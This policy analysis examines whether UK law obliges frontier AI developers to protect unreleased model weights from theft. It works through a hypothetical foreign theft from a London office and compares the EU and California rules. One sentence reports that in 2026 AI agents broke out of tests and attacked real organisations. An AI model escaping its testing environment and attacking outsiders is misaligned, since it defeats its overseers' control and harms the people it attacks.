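The second position is stronger for a new model with abilities that no open-weight model has. Once open-weight models can match it, the first position is right, and keeping its weights from hackers has little public benefit. Developers could therefore protect a model most strictly from the end of training until open-weight models catch up, and less strictly after that. This would cost less than guarding every old model like the newest one. It would also give "proportionate" a meaning that AISI could test, by comparing a developer's closed model with the best open-weight one.

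AISI has already set out most of the reasoning for recommending this. In its July article, it called the risk from publishing a dangerous model's weights "persistent and irreversible", because the developer can no longer control them. The same is true of stolen weights, but the article covers only models that developers chose to publish.

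## What UK law and agreements require of frontier developers

In December 2026, no British law expressly required a frontier developer to protect its model weights. Data protection law covers any personal information the weights contain, and national security law can punish a spy who copies them, but neither ties the level of protection to the damage a stolen model could do. The government had also not yet introduced the bill on the most powerful models that it promised in 2024.

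### The promised law on the most powerful models

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. After winning the election, the party made a weaker commitment in its first King's Speech, which set out the government's plans for new laws. The government would only "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", according to Edwards and Bond's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*.

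In December 2024, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues described a frontier AI bill that UK officials were developing. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, they argued that the bill had to reach beyond Britain because AI companies are scattered around the world and the effects of their models cross borders.

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, repeated the promise when he presented the Code to Parliament. In a written statement dated 3 February 2025, three days after DSIT published the Code, he described it as one part of the government's wider work on AI and said that "highly targeted legislation" would build on the commitments companies had made in Seoul (UK Parliament, *The Government response to the Call for Views*, 2025). Those commitments included investing in protecting unreleased weights, so a law that simply made them compulsory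 would have covered theft of weights. The government has published no draft, so it is impossible to tell whether ministers intended this.

In early December 2025 Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). Ministers hoped to deal with some harms through the Online Safety Act, which covers what people encounter on the internet, not how companies store their models. Hersey's *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* (2025) reported that more than 100 members of both Houses backed a campaign for the promised law that month. The King's Speech of 2026 did not mention an AI bill.

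Pressure grew again in September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked real organisations. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI. A day later, ministers declined to support a backbench bill to ban work on superintelligent AI but left open narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

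Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to the Commons business committee on 23 September that the government had "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days after her article, in a speech published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not announce a frontier AI bill. His clearest instruction to developers, quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, was not to release a system if they could not control its risks. A developer could follow that instruction and still leave an unreleased model vulnerable to theft.

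In early September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Restricting who may use a model does little good if someone can steal its weights, so such a law would have a gap unless it also covered their security.

At the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough as AI improved, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026). He then gave a committee of MPs four principles for an international agreement: human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good (transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Under the fourth, he said developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors,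 not make them available to bad actors". Guarding weights is one of the main ways to do that, but he did not mention it when he set out the principles. He hopes to turn the principles into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027.

### A worked case: careless storage and a foreign thief

Suppose an American developer employs 200 engineers in London. They are working on an unreleased model that can find zero-days, and they keep an unencrypted copy of its weights on a server in Britain that everyone in the office can access. A foreign intelligence service takes over one engineer's account and copies the weights.

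The Code, the European standard and the Seoul commitments would all count against this developer if it had adopted them, but none of them is law. The table shows what the main legislation would have required of the developer before the theft.

| Instrument | In force in December 2026? | Duty on the developer to protect the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Yes | Only so far as the weights contain personal data |
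| Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 | Yes | Probably none for an unreleased model |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | No | None yet; possible later for some developers |
| National Security Act 2023 | Yes | None |
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Yes | None, unless ministers attach conditions to a deal |

The UK GDPR, the main data protection law, requires an organisation to keep personal data secure with measures "appropriate to the risk". It applies to personal data handled in the context of a UK office's activities, even if the servers are abroad. For a serious failure, the regulator can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

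The developer would certainly have this duty for its staff records and its customers' conversations. Whether it has the duty for weights depends on the model. A language model can sometimes repeat names, addresses or other details from its training data, so the regulator could argue that the weights contain personal data. The developer might reply that nobody could realistically extract that data.

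Even if the regulator won that argument, the developer would have to consider only the risk to people whose data it holds, not the risk to a hospital that someone later attacks with the model. A small model trained on patients' records would therefore need strong protection, while a model that can break into hospitals might need little if its developer had trained it on public code. A company must also tell the regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk, but that rule does not require it to report the theft of weights that hold no personal data.

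The NIS Regulations cover operators of essential services, such as energy and water companies, and three kinds of digital business: online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. A developer that sells access to its models might count as a cloud service, though the definition was not written with AI models in mind. If so, it would have to take appropriate and proportionate measures to secure the systems on which that service relies. This duty probably would not extend to a server holding an unreleased model, because customers do not rely on it.

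**The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.** The government introduced this bill on 12 November 2025 to extend the 2018 regulations, according to its *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, the bill had reached its report stage in the Commons by May 2026, when ministers carried it over into the new parliamentary session. It was in the Lords in October and back before MPs in November, but was not yet law at the start of December.

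Training a powerful model would not by itself bring a company within the bill. The bill would cover data centres and managed IT providers, so if the developer rented space in a large British data centre, the operator would have to secure the building and its equipment. But the operator does not decide which of the developer's engineers can open a file, and that was the weakness the thief used. A developer that ran its own large data centre in Britain could be regulated directly as a data centre operator.

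The bill could also reach AI developers through their customers, which is the route Smith expects. According to the UK government, regulators could designate "critical suppliers" to essential and digital services and impose mandatory security requirements on them. In the bill as introduced, designation depends on whether an incident at the supplier could disrupt the essential service, with serious consequences for the economy or daily life. Theft of model weights fits this test badly because the original keeps working after a spy copies it, so the developer's customers notice nothing, and the unreleased model in the London office has no customers.

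The AI clause that ministers added in October would not clearly help either. Miller reads it more narrowly, as covering runaway AI agents. That would exclude a spy who copies a model's files, even though the developer would have lost control of the model in the ordinary sense. When Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. Smith reads the clause more widely, as including sanctions for developers that refuse an inspection or a test. On either reading, the details depend on secondary legislation, which the government planned to write after consulting industry, according to Telecompaper.

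Section 2 of the National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to obtain a trade secret without authority for a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. A frontier model's weights would almost certainly qualify as a trade secret. The definition covers valuable information that its owner would reasonably be expected to protect, whether or not the owner does, so the developer's carelessness would not give the thief a defence.

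The offence protects the developer but imposes no duties on it. The threat of prison is unlikely to deter an intelligence officer working from his own country. It is more likely to deter an insider, such as an engineer in London who copies the weights for a foreign government. If the whole theft takes place abroad, the offence applies only when a British person or company holds the secret, which may exclude weights that the American parent company keeps in the United States.

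**Investment screening.** Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can examine, block or attach conditions to deals that give someone control of a company or a sensitive asset. Buyers of large stakes in certain AI companies must notify the government in advance. If a foreign fund wanted to buy the developer's British subsidiary, ministers could limit who could access the weights as a condition of the deal. Theft involves no deal, so the Act would not be triggered if a state that could not buy the model legally stole it instead.

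**Claims by victims.** If the foreign service later used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the developer for negligence. But English courts seldom hold one party responsible for harm that another deliberately causes. The hospital would also have to prove that the attackers had used this particular model, which they would have good reason to hide. The developer therefore has little reason to expect to pay damages.

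*Agentic AI and cybersecurity*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, draws a distinction that helps to explain these results. It separates the legal duties of AI agent providers, which mainly concern risks to users and other outsiders, from the ordinary security an organisation uses to protect itself. The theft of weights belongs to both categories. The law mostly leaves a company to protect its own property, but once the weights are stolen they become a danger to outsiders.

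### The EU and California

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits signatories to protect their riskiest models from theft and to specify which attackers their defences should stop. It exempts any model that is less capable than a freely downloadable one. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights, but lets them decide how strong that security should be.

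The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the AI Act, which requires adequate cyber security for the most capable general-purpose models. The code's exemption resembles the idea of guarding a model most strictly until open-weight models catch up. The developer in the example would violate SB 53 if it had promised encryption in its framework and the London server had none. A company that had promised very little would be less likely to violate the law.

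A large American developer that sells in Europe probably has to meet both sets of rules already, so Britain could copy either at little extra cost to the company. The EU version would be more useful against the theft in this case, because an assessor could ask whether the developer had planned for insiders and stolen accounts. It would not guarantee protection from an intelligence service, because the code expressly requires signatories to plan for insiders and non-state outside groups, but lets developers judge which other attackers to expect.

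### Agreements and a request from the security minister

The government has also made agreements with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. It presented the Anthropic agreement as a way to improve public services, make scientific discoveries and grow the economy, with "a continued focus" on responsible development. The agreement came from the government's Sovereign AI unit, not AISI, and the announcement did not mention model weights.

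The agreements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind also combined economic aims with cooperation on AI security. A company can train or sell a model in Britain without such an agreement, and courts do not normally enforce memoranda of this kind. Any term on model security would therefore be voluntary, as AISI's access to new models is. A contract to supply the government could be more binding, because officials could make payment depend on a security audit.

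Security minister Dan Jarvis told CYBERUK in Glasgow on 22 April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of zero-days in testing, including critical flaws that people had missed for over two decades (Jarvis, 2026, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*). He warned that AI was lowering the barrier to entry for Britain's adversaries, and told frontier companies that "true responsibility goes beyond releasing enterprise software".

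He asked the companies to help the government develop AI for national cyber defence. He wanted a system that could find and fix weaknesses in the country's most important networks faster than people can, and said that ready-made commercial products would not be enough. He did not ask the companies to protect their models from theft, although a copy of Mythos would have given an adversary the ability he had just described.

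Jarvis made more specific requests of other organisations. He asked every major organisation to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge, which the government would launch that summer. Signatories would make cyber security a board responsibility, join the NCSC's Early Warning service and require their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate. He also announced £90 million to strengthen resilience, partly through help for smaller businesses. A frontier developer could sign the pledge, and its measures would make simple intrusions harder, but it sets no additional requirements for companies that hold a model like Mythos.

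Jarvis may have had a practical reason not to press the companies. He needed their engineers for the defence project, and in the same speech he welcomed the news that OpenAI had chosen Britain for its first permanent home outside the United States and that Anthropic planned to expand its British staff to 800. He did not present any security request as a condition of either move.

### The case for a binding duty

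In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that the evidence now supports Labour's promise to regulate powerful models. He writes that in 2024, when the best systems could barely search the web, the case for regulation relied heavily on abilities that models might one day have. He thinks they now have those abilities. AISI's tests support him on model weights in particular, because a stolen model would now give a hacker far more help than one would have in 2023.

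The Commons business committee, which Liam Byrne chairs, focuses instead on who decides whether a model is safe to release. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session, with safeguards that apply during development as well as after deployment. Safeguards during development are important for preventing theft because stealing an unreleased model gives a thief the longest lead.

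The government's critics also doubt that its recent announcements will change anything. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said after Narayan's October speech that it contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and "no obligation on AI developers". Even incident reporting was only under consideration, she said, and might fall to the operators of essential services that are attacked. In the London case, the hospital would then have to report the intrusion, but the developer would not have to report the theft that made it possible.

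Some developers now want intervention too. Burnham told MPs that people in the leading companies, including Anthropic, had said it was needed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for AI legislation in November. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* says they include risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development. The developers' support is useful but calls for some caution, because a company that already spends heavily on security has a commercial interest in rules that make its rivals do the same.

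### Growth and early access to new models

Ministers have often put growth first. When MPs debated AI safety in December 2025, Narayan began his reply with prosperity and the government's plans for AI growth zones, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025). Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks argued more directly against strict rules. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, she warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness", but supported what she called practical, robust security guardrails.

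Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. In her view, Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own, so it depends on quick access to foreign models, including for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers do.

The figures are weaker evidence against a duty to store model weights securely than against some other rules. Britain's figure was 7% without any frontier AI law. The EU's differs by four percentage points, and the AI Act may explain only part of that gap, because European data protection and competition rules also affect releases. A duty to store weights securely need not delay a release, since the developer could meet it while training the model and an inspector could check the servers without approving the product.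 Delay would become likely only if the law prohibited a release before the inspection was finished.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee replies that growth depends on trust. It calculates from OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to British output each year and leave the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but only if businesses and the public trust AI enough to use it. The committee thinks recent incidents have already damaged that trust. Its figures estimate the possible benefit of AI, not the effect of regulation, so they don't show that a duty would bring in more than it costs. But if growth does depend on trust, a serious attack with a stolen model could slow growth as well as harm its victims.

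### Developers based abroad

Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, which the committee describes as beyond Britain's jurisdictional reach. Narayan concludes that no country can deal with these problems alone, and Burnham has accordingly focused on the G20. An international rule would also prevent a developer from protecting the British copy of a model while neglecting the American one.

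Caputo and colleagues saw the same difficulty in 2024 but treated it as a reason to give the law an international scope. Britain has some means of enforcing such a law, because Google DeepMind is based in London and the American companies are hiring there. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Parliament could also make security a condition.

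The London case shows the limits of each approach. If the duty applied only to British offices, the developer could comply by removing the 200 engineers' access and keeping the weights in California. That would close the route the thief used, but a copy stolen in California would be just as dangerous to a British hospital. If the duty applied to every company that sells in Britain, it would also cover the Californian servers, but someone would have to inspect them. American officials might well object to British inspectors at their leading AI companies, particularly after the White House asked developers in September to withhold new models from AISI.

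Britain could avoid some of this by accepting an independent audit carried out in the developer's own country. Burnham suggested something similar under his third principle, when he said that independent experts might work inside the companies. Such experts could check who can open the weight files as well as how the model behaves. How well they could do this would depend on their access, and Byrne complained at the same hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that one evaluator published.

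A duty on developers would also do nothing about models that anyone can download. Narayan told his audience in October that open distribution makes it "impossible to be an isolated island". This objection is weak for a new model that no open-weight model can match, and an exemption like the one in the EU code would exclude other models from the duty.

### AISI's dependence on cooperation

AISI has no legal right to test new models, so it could lose access to them in a dispute over security. The business committee's proposals take some account of this risk. The committee wants the government to protect and strengthen the voluntary cooperation that AISI's work depends on. It also proposes a separate regulator, which would leave AISI as a scientific body.

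Keeping AISI separate from the regulator would help AISI's staff keep the trust of the engineers they work with. It might not do much to reassure the companies' lawyers, who would know that the regulator acted on AISI's evidence. A developer facing a fine could still retaliate by giving AISI less time with its next model.

According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments to the cyber bill that would give AISI statutory powers instead. Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience because he thought a bill limited to 12 infrastructure sectors was too narrow. The government opposed a single regulator. A legal right of access would make AISI less dependent on the companies' goodwill, but the events of September showed that it would still depend on the US government's goodwill.

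A security duty need not involve AISI's tests. The NCSC could advise a regulator on whether a developer's controls would stop a given kind of attacker, and AISI would only have to say how capable the model was. AISI already makes such judgements, and published some in 2026 without losing the companies' cooperation.

### How strict would a duty need to be?

Much of the disagreement depends on how much protection Parliament would require. A duty to stop criminals and dishonest employees would be fairly cheap for a company such as Anthropic, which says it designed its ASL-3 precautions against such attackers. The duty would mainly affect careless developers like the one in London, and it would do little to deter foreign states, which are the most capable thieves.

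A duty to stop attacks by states would address the danger ministers talk about most, but it would cost far more than the lower duty, slow research and take years to meet. The objections about growth and foreign developers are also much stronger against it. Parliament could begin with the lower duty and raise it for models with exceptional abilities, giving companies enough notice to build the defences.

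A duty to report theft would be easier still. The cyber bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If frontier developers had to tell the NCSC as quickly when someone copied their weights, hospitals could speed up their repairs before the thief had the model running. The developer in London would not need to build a costly new system. The main difficulty is that a developer that left its weights unencrypted on an open server might never notice the theft.
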